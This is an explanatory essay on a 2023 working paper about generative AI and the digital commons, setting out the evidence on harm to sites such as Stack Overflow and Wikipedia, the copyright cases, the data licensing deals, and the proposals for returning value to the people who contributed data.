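# "Generative AI and the Digital Commons": the Collective Intelligence Project's case for commons-based AI governance

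## What does the paper claim, and where did it come from?

*Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) is a working paper on AI policy by Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth, two of the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that seeks ways to give the public a say in how powerful technologies develop. Huang and Siddarth argue that companies build generative AI from shared online resources, the "digital commons", that the resulting models may degrade those resources, and that no process exists for returning the value companies capture to the people who produced the data. They think existing law is poorly suited to the problem because privacy law covers data about individuals and copyright covers particular works, while much of what went into the models came from large numbers of people building on one another's contributions.

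"Generative AI and the Digital Commons" weighs four remedies others have proposed (taxes on data, retraining for workers whose jobs AI takes over, stricter copyright, and payment to individuals for their data). It then proposes three of its own: consortia to monitor and audit models, data contributions by AI companies, and ownership or governance rights for people who supply training data.

### The models and the commons

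Huang and Siddarth call the models they discuss generative foundation models. A foundation model is a neural network that developers train on large and varied data and can then adapt to many tasks. A generative one produces text, images, code or some other sequence in response to a prompt. Their examples include OpenAI's GPT family, the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and Google's BERT. BERT is a slightly odd example because it is better at filling in missing words than at writing.

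A developer can adapt such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, targeted set of examples or human judgements so that it suits a particular use. This matters for the argument because companies tend to get fine-tuning data differently from the broad data used in the initial training. The broad data comes mostly from scraping the web, but people often have to produce fine-tuning data on purpose, which puts them in a position to ask for something in return.

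The firmest part of the thesis is that the models depend on the commons. Developers trained them on Wikipedia, books, billions of Reddit comments and, in the case of Stable Diffusion, LAION-5B, a collection of five billion image-text pairs. They also relied on institutions: Common Crawl, a nonprofit that keeps an open archive of web pages; Creative Commons, which supplies open licences; and the volunteers behind open-source software. OpenAI used the "karma" scores that Reddit users give one another's posts to help choose the pages for WebText, a dataset behind the GPT family.

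Huang and Siddarth are more tentative about the rest. They list seven risks, from a flood of low-quality content to unpredictable behaviour by highly capable systems, and add that researchers had so far studied very few of them in generative models, and none extensively. They write that companies may take a disproportionate share of the profits, but acknowledge that users also benefit and that some of those users helped to make the data. They ask whether public data creates an *obligation* to reward the people who made it, but leave the question open. The answer matters because someone who thinks that publishing a thing openly means letting others profit from it could accept their whole description and still see nothing that needs correcting.

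By "commons" they mean, more specifically, common-pool resources: resources that are hard to fence off and that one person's use can deplete for others. Economists call a good of which one person's use leaves less for everyone else "rival". A fishery has both properties, since anyone with a boat can get at the fish and every fish landed is one fewer for the rest. (Whether a text that anyone can copy is rival in this sense is another matter.)

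Huang and Siddarth define the *digital* commons as having two parts. The first is information, meaning online resources that "we all benefit from, own and contribute to together", such as wikis, snapshots in Internet archives, images under Creative Commons licences and public software repositories. The second is the collective infrastructure that supports it, which may be physical (Internet cables), institutional (the bodies that set technical standards for the web) or technical (open-source libraries). They expect this infrastructure to grow as AI spreads and to include datasets, models and software such as PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks.

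This definition is broad. The information half also includes Reddit and *The Guardian*, which are both owned by companies. Huang and Siddarth acknowledge that private entities host much of the material and that collective control over it varies. They group these resources together because access is reasonably open, with few barriers to using them or contributing to them. Anyone can read *The Guardian*, but it doesn't fit even this criterion very well because hardly anyone can write for it.

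Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder (2020) define a digital commons much more narrowly in *Digital commons*, an article that Huang and Siddarth quote on the threats a commons faces. Under this narrower definition, people must share the resource in ways that prevent enclosure (its withdrawal behind paywalls, exclusive licences or similar barriers) and let everyone build on it, and a community must govern it. Wikipedia and free software easily meet these conditions, but a newspaper that reserves its copyright does not.

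The broad version still has some merit, because an account of what went into the models would miss a lot if it left out Reddit. But it means "the commons" no longer refers to a community that could run the resource or receive money on its behalf. Wikipedia has such a community, whereas Reddit has users, volunteer moderators and shareholders, who may well want different things.

### Where the idea of a commons comes from

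The best-known argument about shared resources comes from Hardin (1968), who imagined herdsmen sharing a pasture in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds but bears only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing, so it is rational for him to keep adding animals. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, and the pasture fails. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. Huang and Siddarth have this argument in mind when they warn that individual actors can free-ride on shared resources or poison them, doing great collective harm.

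The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying whether it has to end like that, and reported in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), that it often does not. Her colleagues read more than 500 case studies to find those with usable records. Eighteen of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves performed well, a higher share than among government-run systems. Thirty-three of 44 groups of inshore fishers had worked out informal rules about who could fish where, and how.

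Laboratory experiments supported the same conclusion. Eight subjects divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one, whose return depended on how much everyone put in. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would put a total of 64 tokens into the shared pool, although 36 would have earned them considerably more. Subjects who could not talk to each other did even worse than predicted. Once they could talk, they overused the pool less, even though nothing forced them to keep their promises.

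Ostrom found that Hardin's bleak prediction still holds up rather well where users do not know one another and cannot communicate. That exception is relevant to the Internet, where most of the people whose writing trains a model have never met. In a later encyclopaedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin wrote that ruin was inevitable in an "unmanaged commons".

Ostrom also distinguished the nature of a resource from who owns it. A common-pool resource can belong to a government, a private owner, a community or nobody. On that view, Reddit's threads can be treated as a commons even though the company has shareholders. But Ostrom classified knowledge as a public good, which one person's use does not diminish, rather than as a common-pool resource.

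In the mid-1990s, people began applying the idea of a commons to information as well as pastures. Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, describe Internet users and scholars who noticed congestion, free riding and "pollution" on the web and recognised these problems from the older literature. Hess and Ostrom use "commons" more loosely than the textbook term "common-pool resource", to mean any resource that a group shares and that is prone to social dilemmas, situations in which what suits each person harms the group. They note that most knowledge does not run down with use and that the more people share it, the better, but that it is vulnerable to enclosure, pollution and a failure to maintain it. Huang and Siddarth's worries about generative AI are much closer to these dangers than to the overgrazing of Hardin's pasture.

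Siddarth had already applied the idea to AI with the economist Glen Weyl in the World Economic Forum's *The case for the digital commons* (2021). They argued that data suits a commons because "both inputs and impacts are fundamentally shared", and that wide access lets other people build on data while private silos prevent it. Huang and Siddarth quote the passage at length. Siddarth and Weyl's main evidence came from Taiwan, where the civic hacking group g0v worked with the digital minister, Audrey Tang, on infrastructure that let people pool data and keep a share of its ownership. Participants used it to measure pollution across the country, with better results than expensive sensors from government and business, and later to build contact-tracing and mask-rationing tools. The article includes large machine-learning models among the things that would benefit from commons governance, but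 only those "trained on data created in a Creative Commons framework".

Taiwan is a favorable example because people there joined a project whose purpose they could see, while the people whose posts ended up in GPT-3 did not. It is decent evidence that a data commons can work when people set out to build one, but much weaker evidence that anyone can declare one after the fact.

At about this time, Siddarth was also arguing that individual ownership of data makes little sense. Siddarth, then at Microsoft, favoured cooperatives that would act for the people who produce data, an alternative presented in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). In a talk, *Co-owning the Future with Data Cooperatives @ Stanford HAI*, Siddarth gave the example of a company that sequences the genes of two parents and one of their two children. The company then knows a great deal about the other child, who never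 consented. Siddarth concluded that nobody can own such data but that somebody has to govern it.

### The organisation behind the paper

CIP began in late 2022. Siddarth later told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that people had wondered why anyone would leave a good job at Microsoft for something so niche. Huang had been one of the many authors of DeepMind's paper on Gopher, an early large language model. With a third founder, Jasmine Wang, they launched the organisation publicly in early February 2023. In a launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Collective Intelligence Project invited collaborators and asked for help in raising $200,000, since its first funding traced back to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed three months earlier, and the founders were unsure whether they could spend it. (TIME, profiling CIP in 2024, named only Siddarth and Huang as founders.)

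The launch came with a whitepaper in which the Collective Intelligence Project describes a "transformative technology trilemma". The project argues that people who think about technologies powerful enough to change society tend to assume they must trade off progress (more capable technology), participation (public input and self-determination) and safety (avoiding disproportionate risks), and that each camp ends up sacrificing one of the three.

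"Capitalist acceleration" sacrifices safety for progress. Markets make the decisions, the public takes part as consumers and investors, and startups develop AI or biotechnology quickly with little oversight. "Authoritarian technocracy" sacrifices participation for safety. Only a few companies or states may develop dangerous technologies, and surveillance keeps everyone else compliant. One of CIP's examples is China's zero-Covid policy, which ended with protests and an abrupt reversal. "Shared stagnation" sacrifices progress for participation. Its supporters want local production and direct democracy and distrust new technology. CIP objects that they would underinvest in things people need, such as nuclear power and new medicines.

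CIP argues that the trade-offs in its "trilemma" are often assumptions and that better institutions could open a "fourth path", whereas the word usually implies that nobody can have all three. The whitepaper illustrates the three camps but doesn't show that real people divide so neatly into them, and many who want regulation would say they also want progress. The trilemma is probably most useful as a statement of what CIP's founders were reacting against.

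Two lines of work follow from it. The first, "value elicitation", means finding out what people want from a technology and combining answers that conflict. Early plans for it included a citizens' assembly on decisions about deploying language models. The second is to remake the institutions that fund, build and govern technology, because knowing what the public wants is of little use if nobody can act on it. Here CIP listed the "CI corporation", a type of company that caps investors' returns, and a joint project with Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, which looked for ways to govern generative models by treating the problems they cause as commons problems. The working paper belongs to this second line. It is mostly about who should hold which rights and duties, and has little on how to consult the public.

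Much of the argument was in place before CIP went public. In *Generative AI and Democracy @ iWORD 2022*, a talk at a workshop on democracy in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, Huang suggested setting up consortia to monitor the commons, requiring companies to share data about how they deploy AI, and giving people more ownership of the models their data trains. At the same event, in *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*, Siddarth asked whether human feedback, the best available way of correcting a model's errors, could be a basis for sharing ownership of it. Huang also raised the hope that generative AI might ease the usual undersupply of public goods by making them quicker to produce. The paper makes a similar point only in parentheses.

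Huang and Siddarth explain their motives on CIP's page for the paper. They started from the hypothesis that data is a "high-value lever of governance". Companies need good data to build good models, so whoever supplies it can set terms. Researchers also need data on how people use the models before they can judge the economic effects. But suppliers can set terms only for data that companies still want, so they have little leverage over text the companies have already copied. That may be why the paper's most ambitious proposal, a stake in the model in return for data, concentrates on human feedback and fine-tuning.

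CIP had published the paper by 7 February 2023, when Open Future's *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) announced it to readers interested in open knowledge. Huang and Siddarth posted a nearly identical version, with full citations, to the preprint server arXiv on 20 March. They thank, among others, Weyl, the writer Cory Doctorow and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The working paper contains no experiments or new data, and it briefly lists arguments for and against each existing remedy. After sketching their ownership proposal, Huang and Siddarth write that the details need further research and that they welcome comments.

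## Does generative AI damage the commons it is trained on?

Huang and Siddarth tie four of their seven risks directly to the commons. Generative models can fill the web with easily produced material that is false, biased or poor. They can supply personalised persuasion and disinformation, which weakens the public debate that democracy relies on. They can make online content more alike, because so much of it comes from the same few models. They can also give people less reason to contribute to open sites. Two further risks, that AI will concentrate economic power and that it will automate jobs or make them precarious, relate to the commons only through the question of what companies owe the people whose data they used. Huang and Siddarth do not link the remaining risk, unpredictable harm from highly capable systems, to the commons.

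*Generative AI and the Digital Commons* acknowledged in 2023 that "very few of these issues have been studied", so its list is a set of hypotheses. Researchers have since tested some of them, especially the one about contributing to open sites. But *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana et al., 2025) still presented several of the main dangers as open questions. That paper came out of a workshop that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised, and its 24 authors include Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder, who wrote the narrower definition of a digital commons.

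### How the damage would happen

Generative models can pollute the commons because they write much faster than people, and some of what they write is wrong in ways that are hard to spot. People put the results into blogs, product reviews and marketing pages. Later web crawls collect these pages, and new models trained on them lean towards old patterns and repeat old mistakes. Huang and Siddarth compare this to radiocarbon dating, where standard techniques can't accurately date samples from after a certain time because of nuclear weapons and climate change. Their best real examples predate ChatGPT. Much of the Scots Wikipedia turned out to be wrong, and bots had written most of the articles in the Cebuano and Swedish editions, but researchers trained models on Wikipedia because they considered it reliable.

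People begin to withdraw from the commons when they get answers from a chatbot and never visit the sites the answers came from. Some of them would have become contributors, so the sites get less new material and the models eventually have less to learn from. Researchers call this the "paradox of reuse". People may also hold work back because they fear that AI will replace them or because nobody credits them. Huang and Siddarth cite the artist Greg Rutkowski, whose pictures became popular with users of image generators because he attached text descriptions to them. An artist in that position has a reason to stop writing descriptions, which would harm blind people as well as AI companies.

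Enclosure happens when creators and platforms close off access. An artist might post work on Facebook, where outsiders cannot scrape it, instead of on an open site such as ArtStation. That gives more power to the companies that already wall off information.

The paper also considers the opposite possibility, that models might help more people write and draw, increasing total creative output.

### Withdrawal at Stack Overflow

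Programmers have almost stopped asking new questions on Stack Overflow, a site where they answer one another's questions in public. Users asked 207,169 questions in March 2014, the busiest month, and 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The monthly total fell to 17,915 by December 2024 and to 969 by September 2026, according to public data collected in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026).

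So the decline began long before ChatGPT, and many programmers blame the site's culture, in which moderators quickly closed questions as duplicates and beginners were treated rudely. But the earlier decline averaged only about 7% a year. At that rate, the site would still have received around 80,000 questions in September 2026, more than eighty times the actual number. This projection is crude, but it's hard to see how the site's culture could account for a gap that large.

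Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs made a more careful comparison in 2024, which Noroozian and colleagues summarise. Six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to similar sites serving Russia and China, where people could not readily use ChatGPT. Anything that reduced activity on programming forums everywhere should have affected those sites too, so the difference is a reasonable estimate of ChatGPT's effect. If some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions, the true effect was larger. However, the estimate covers only the first six months, when the models were far worse at programming than they are now.

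Stack Overflow says that people mistake a change in how programmers reach its knowledge for a loss of that knowledge. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a senior vice-president concedes that 64% of respondents to the company's 2026 survey visit less often for simple questions. But he or she adds that developers report asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI-generated answers. The remaining questions may well be better, but the site could be getting more advanced questions in total than in November 2022 only if fewer than one in a hundred questions were advanced then.

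AI has become much better at programming even though one of the main sites it learned from has lost most of its activity, which seems to conflict with the paradox of reuse. Vincent and Pham try to explain why in their 2026 essay, *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*. They trace the paradox to about 2015, when Google started showing answers from Wikipedia without attribution. Adding links mostly solved that problem. It returned with the first chatbots, which had no links, and later chatbots learned to search the web and cite pages.

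Vincent and Pham think contributions have moved and may not have shrunk. A programmer who fixes a bug with a coding agent leaves a detailed record, which the AI company can train on unless the programmer has opted out. Everyone who uses the next model gets some of the benefit. Vincent and Pham call this a "quasi-enclosure". The data sits on private servers, but companies currently sell access to the models so cheaply that the result looks much like a public good. They could raise the price or end the service at any time.

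The essay has no new data, and its suggestion that people may be putting *more* effort into producing knowledge rests mostly on the impression that many people are building software with AI. Vincent and Pham also acknowledge that it may be too early for some of the harm to show. Still, their account explains how people could leave Stack Overflow while the models kept improving. It also means Huang and Siddarth's hope and fear could both come true, with people producing more knowledge but sharing less of it openly.

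### Withdrawal at Wikipedia

Wikipedia's losses are much smaller and harder to attribute to AI. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts it, reported that human page views had fallen roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. The Pew Research Center gives the same figure in its overview of the site.

In May 2025 the Foundation noticed unusually heavy traffic, mostly from Brazil, that appeared to be human but came from bots designed to evade detection (FlowingData, 2025). The Foundation improved its filters and recounted the traffic from March to August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*. If it did not recount the 2024 figures in the same way, some of the fall in traffic could come from the stricter filter. The Foundation blames both generative AI and social media for the fall and doesn't say how much is due to each.

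Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, isolated one part of AI's effect. Google made AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but began to do so in the European Union only in early 2025. The researchers therefore compared how many visits search engines sent to the English and German versions of about 500,000 articles between December 2023 and December 2024. They did the same with French.

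Monthly search visits to the average English article fell 15.7% after the change, from 4,222 to 3,559. The German versions lost 10.8% over the same period, even though most of their readers live where Google had not yet introduced the summaries. English traffic therefore fell 5.45% relative to German traffic (0.8430 / 0.8916 = 0.9455), and 4.82% relative to French traffic. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at about 100 million visits a month. On these figures, roughly two-thirds of the fall in English search visits would have happened without AI Overviews.

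The effect on searches that display a summary is probably larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google shows summaries for only some searches. But the method assumes that the English and German editions would otherwise have followed the same trend. The result holds if their trends diverged by up to 40% of the largest change seen before May 2024 (35% for French), which is a fairly modest allowance. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of search referrals as the measure.

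A site can lose visits without losing contributions. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that fewer visits may bring fewer volunteers and donors, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that visits fall. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues of popular, recently created Wikipedia articles. After ChatGPT's release, the articles that most resembled its output lost more readers than the others, but the evidence that people also edited them less was weaker. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews, possibly because the summaries often link to Reddit. Whether reuse hurts a site seems to depend a good deal on whether the AI product sends people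 back to it.

### Enclosure and its side effects

Site owners usually tell unwanted crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Noroozian and colleagues report that *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, found a significant rise in these restrictions and in terms of service that forbid scraping. Some artists use tools such as Glaze and Nightshade, which alter images to make them less useful for training, and companies now sell services that block crawlers.

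AI's role is easier to establish here than at Stack Overflow, because many site owners put up these barriers specifically to keep AI crawlers out. The barriers' effect is less clear. A robots.txt file is only a request, and it fails if a crawler ignores it or uses a false name. It also doesn't affect copies that companies made years ago.

The barriers affect people they were not meant for. Noroozian and colleagues point out that blocking crawlers can shut out web archives, libraries and academic researchers along with AI companies, because current standards don't distinguish well between purposes for crawling. A rich company can buy the data or pay people to produce it, but an archive often can't. The workshop paper also describes another kind of enclosure, in which commercial firms control many digital copies of public domain books and claim exclusive rights to use them for AI training.

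But not every barrier damages the commons. Ostrom thought that a lasting commons needs clear boundaries, and Noroozian and colleagues appeal to her when they ask for more precise ways to specify who may use what. Wikipedia's community would be managing a commons if it slowed down crawlers so that readers could get through, whereas a company might use the same software to lock up its users' posts and sell them.

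### Pollution and model collapse

The AI-written share of the web is difficult to measure, for reasons that Huang and Siddarth foresaw. As models improve, their text more closely resembles human writing, and people who build detectors compete with people who want to evade them. It is also unclear whether to count a page that a person wrote and a model polished, or thousands of model-written pages that nobody reads.

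Siming Huang and colleagues found a growing amount of AI-generated content on Wikipedia in 2025, according to Noroozian and colleagues, who worry most about small communities, such as the editors of minority-language editions. Convincing text with invented sources takes a long time to check, and these editors have little time. A model that can write passably in a small language could therefore do the most harm in the editions with the fewest people to check its text.

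Generative AI may also degrade future models through "model collapse," in which models trained on the output of earlier models become more repetitive and less capable with each generation. The risk depends heavily on whether synthetic text replaces human text or is added to it.

When each model trains only on the previous one's output, rare things tend to disappear while common ones survive. Suppose one web page in 10,000 mentions a certain rare bird, and a company trains a model on 10,000 pages chosen at random. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. In that case the model won't write about the bird, and neither will later models trained only on its output. Even if the bird survives the first round, it faces a similar risk in the next.

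Now suppose the company keeps the original pages and adds the synthetic ones to them. The bird can't vanish from the data, although the growing amount of synthetic text may bury it. This is closer to what a sensible developer would do, since old crawls still exist and developers can filter new ones. It may be partly why models have kept improving as AI-written text has spread. Huang and Siddarth claimed only that synthetic text might make further improvement harder, especially if developers did not filter it carefully.

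Old crawls contain nothing about what happened after they were made. Cornelißen notes that programmers now produce hardly any public questions and answers about new software, and that it is still unclear whether models can learn enough from documentation and code alone. Filtering plausible nonsense out of training data protects only the model, since people can still find those pages through a search engine.

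### Can anyone use up a text?

Huang and Siddarth define a commons as rival, but on the next page they praise the shared benefits of "non-rivalrous digital goods". The same text can't be both rival and non-rival. A hundred companies can train on a Wikipedia article, and all of it will still be there for the next reader. Hardin's pasture failed because the animals ate the grass, and a critic could fairly say that training doesn't use up the text in the same way.

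One reply is that a commons also includes whatever keeps the text available and up to date, and that people can use that up. Server capacity is the simplest example. Noroozian and colleagues recount that in April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that crawlers accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic. Bandwidth for downloading its images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, and the Foundation struggled to serve human readers during spikes in traffic. "Our content is free," it wrote, "but our infrastructure is not." This is rivalry in the textbook sense, because a crawler's request takes up capacity that a reader needs.

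The 65% refers only to the most expensive traffic, and not all crawlers collect data for AI. The disguised bots of May 2025 suggest that a host can't easily limit heavy users, so the traffic may be more than an ordinary expense to be managed by limiting them or buying more servers. If so, the servers are a common-pool resource, and the paper's definition fits them better than it fits Wikipedia's articles.

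Readers' attention and contributors' effort are rival too, since time spent on one site can't be spent on another. The evidence that generative AI draws them away is strong for Stack Overflow and moderate for Wikipedia. But *any* good competitor takes attention away, and few people would say that a better encyclopaedia had damaged a commons by drawing off Wikipedia's readers. Vincent and Pham separate this general competition for attention from the narrower complaint that an AI product answers with a site's own material and gives it no credit. Using the material this way is much closer to free-riding.

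Trust is the hardest of these to test. Huang and Siddarth worry that opponents could dismiss a genuine popular movement as the work of AI, and Noroozian and colleagues similarly suggest that doubt about what is synthetic could become an excuse for censorship. Both concerns are plausible, but neither paper measures how far trust has fallen or how much AI has contributed to the decline.

Apart from the load on servers, most of this damage comes from how companies use a model after training it. If a company trained a model on all of Wikipedia and never used it, Wikipedia would lose almost nothing. But people would stop visiting Wikipedia if a chatbot's answers were good enough, even if the chatbot had been trained entirely on text its developer had paid for.

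## How should the value drawn from shared data be returned?

Huang and Siddarth weigh four remedies that others had proposed for the effects of generative AI. They see some merit in each but think most do not address many of the risks listed in the paper.

A data dividend is a tax or levy on companies that profit from data. A government can enforce it against a few companies without asking millions of people for their consent, and it can spend the money on public goods, including digital ones. An earlier proposal for California suggested education or "baby bonds". It is hard to decide what to tax, because the company that trains a model is often not the one that sells a product using it, and there is no obvious way to count the pieces of data in a model. One state or country also can't easily tax a model that people use everywhere.

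Retraining or direct payments would quickly help workers whose jobs AI takes over. But it's hard to know which skills will still be useful in ten years, and Huang and Siddarth suspect that broader welfare and economic reforms would do more. This remedy also has little to do with data, since an illustrator who loses work would get the same help whether or not a company had trained on their pictures.

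Stricter copyright would make companies buy licences for the data they train on. Its main advantage is that the laws and courts already exist. But Huang and Siddarth expected judges to find most training lawful, and they feared that licensing would favour companies with large private stores of data. Large rightsholders could also add training rights to their standard contracts.

Under individual data ownership, companies would pay each person for the rights to their data. This gives the clearest link between what people contribute and what they receive. But much of the text on the web is hard to trace to an owner, and the payments would go mostly to the people who spend the most time online. Publishers could also use contracts to collect these rights, as they could with copyright.

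### Copyright in the courts

Copyright has been tested far more thoroughly than the other three since 2023. The American doctrine of fair use allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, why someone copied a work and whether the copying harms the market for the original. Huang and Siddarth thought most training would qualify because models usually transform their sources enough. They were less sure about models that people prompt to imitate a particular artist.

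The first rulings on generative models mostly went the way they expected. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by three authors, that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Another judge ruled for Meta the same month in *Kadrey v. Meta*, though EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes that both judges ruled only on the uses and evidence before them. A month before these rulings, the US Copyright Office had said that some training might be fair use and some might not.

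An appeals court then ruled against a company that had trained an AI system on a competitor's work. ROSS Intelligence trained its legal search engine on about 25,000 memos based on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions in its Westlaw database. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that ROSS's use of the headnotes was not fair use because its purpose was very similar to Westlaw's and ROSS aimed to compete directly with Westlaw.

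The opinion notes that ROSS's system was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing opinions, so it is an imperfect guide to cases about chatbots. But a chatbot can also draw readers away from the sites it learned from, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, published Madigan's (2026) *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the decision "Does a Disservice to Fair Use".

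*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that the question was still open on 5 November 2026. The forecast has held up reasonably well for generative models, but it would be rash to plan a compensation system that depends on its being right or wrong.

The largest payment so far came from the part of *Bartz* that Anthropic lost. AP (2026) reported that in July 2026 a judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement covering more than 482,000 books, about 91% of which had been claimed by authors or publishers. That is about $3,000 a book before the deductions for costs, fees and expenses listed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*.

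The settlement only resembles the return of value that Huang and Siddarth wanted, because Anthropic was paying for how it got the books. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys a book and scans it for training owes the author nothing further. According to Bricker Graydon's *Anthropic AI*, the settlement releases Anthropic only from claims about its conduct up to 25 August 2025. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), expects plaintiffs in other cases to treat $3,000 a work as a starting point. That will probably be easier where they can show piracy. The settlement covers only books from two pirate libraries, so it doesn't help someone who spent years editing Wikipedia.

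### Who gets paid for licensed data

Companies have also bought a lot of data without a court order. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly disclosed deals and looked for provisions that shared revenue with the people who made the data. They found such provisions in six deals, only one of which had a public revenue figure, $2,500. Fifteen deals with no sign of revenue sharing had disclosed values totalling $677.3 million.

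Reddit is the example closest to Huang and Siddarth's concerns. Jia and colleagues report that by early 2024 it had earned $203 million from data licences and had paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. They also report that Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year, so the $203 million is more likely to be the total value of multi-year contracts than money Reddit had already received.

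Reddit could reply that it hosts the discussions for free and that its users accepted terms letting it license their comments. That may settle the legal question, but most of those users agreed before anyone thought of their comments as training data. News Corp's deal, worth roughly $250 million over five years, contains no known royalty for journalists, but News Corp pays them wages, whereas Reddit's users are unpaid.

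The warning that licensing would favour large rightsholders looks right. Fifty-seven of the 73 deals do not disclose what the buyer paid, and some may share revenue without saying so, but this undisclosed sharing would have to be extensive to change the overall picture.

### A stake in return for data

Huang and Siddarth propose giving people ownership or governance rights in return for data that improves a model. They describe several arrangements, which differ mainly in who supplies the data and who negotiates.

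The simplest proposal involves ordinary users. Developers improve chatbots by asking people to rate or compare answers, then training the model to produce the kind people prefer. Huang and Siddarth suggest that users who give this feedback could receive a stake. They mention that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had expressed interest in rewarding ChatGPT users with "credits", but they also consider something closer to shares. Credits are a discount on a product, while shares pay out if the company does well. Neither gives the holder a vote unless the terms include one. Rewards would also attract people and bots who click at random, so the developer would need to check the quality of the feedback.

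People with specialist knowledge could supply fine-tuning data, individually or in groups. Huang and Siddarth hope that knowing where the data came from would make it easier to trace claims and provide citations, and so reduce a model's false statements. This is somewhat optimistic, because a model's answer usually draws on many examples at once, and a record of who supplied each one doesn't show where a particular sentence came from.

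Some of the most valuable data is private. A hospital's records could help a model diagnose disease, and a bank's could help it detect fraud. Huang and Siddarth propose that organisations like these act as fiduciaries, which means they would have a legal duty to serve the people the data describes. They would let developers train on the data using methods that protect privacy, and the benefits could go to the organisation or back to the community. The duty matters because a hospital short of money might otherwise accept a deal its patients would oppose. Huang and Siddarth expect that governments would eventually have to regulate these arrangements.

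If a developer wants data from a clearly defined group, such as particular artists, a nonprofit data trust could negotiate for all of them. Alternatively, the artists could train their own image model together, set its rules and sell access to it. Siddarth had earlier made a similar case for data cooperatives as a way to co-own AI models. A trust manages data on its contributors' behalf, while the members of a cooperative own it and make the decisions.

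Huang and Siddarth don't say how large any of these stakes should be or who would value the data. They suggest starting with individual case studies, which could then inform policy for the broader public.

### What would a share be worth?

The following example uses invented numbers for illustration, except for the revenue figure. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of the year.

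Suppose Anthropic gave 1% of that revenue to everyone whose writing on the web had helped to train its models, and that there were a billion such people. Each would receive

$17,000,000,000 × 0.01 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = $0.17.

Now suppose that 500 artists supply the fine-tuning data for an image product that brings in $2 million, and that they negotiate a 10% share. Each would receive

$2,000,000 × 0.10 ÷ 500 = $400.

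Although the public's total is 850 times as large as the artists', each artist gets over 2,000 times as much as each web contributor. Raising the public's share to 10% would bring the payment to $1.70 a person, which might be less than it costs to find and pay each one. A share of profits could be worth even less, since Fortune also reported that Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter.

The example exposes a gap in Huang and Siddarth's case. Their argument about obligation concerns the vast number of people whose work companies have already used, but their proposal rewards people who can be identified and have something new to offer. Someone who answered questions on Stack Overflow for ten years may have contributed more to today's models than any of the 500 artists, but can't withhold answers that companies have already used.

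Keeping the public's money together would make more sense. Seventeen cents is useless to almost anyone, but $170 million a quarter would pay for many servers and editors at the sites that models learn from. That is more or less a data dividend, a remedy that Huang and Siddarth thought might be less relevant here because its designers aimed it at companies that hoard user data.

### Is good data scarce enough to bargain with?

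Huang and Siddarth base their stake-for-data proposal on the premise that a lack of good data holds back AI developers and will continue to. To support the claim that human text is running short, they cite a 2022 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that developers would run out of high-quality language data by 2026.

At the end of 2026, models are still improving quickly. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues revised their forecast of when developers would have used up the existing stock of text to some time between 2026 and 2032. Continued progress doesn't refute a forecast about the supply of text, but it does suggest that running short of text matters less than Huang and Siddarth supposed, because developers have found other things to train on.

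One of these is synthetic data, which models produce. It works best where a computer can check the result. For example, a developer can have a model write a thousand programs, test them and train on the ones that pass, without any programmer's help. Synthetic data is much less useful for things a computer can't check, such as what a frightened patient needs to hear or what happened in a small town last week.

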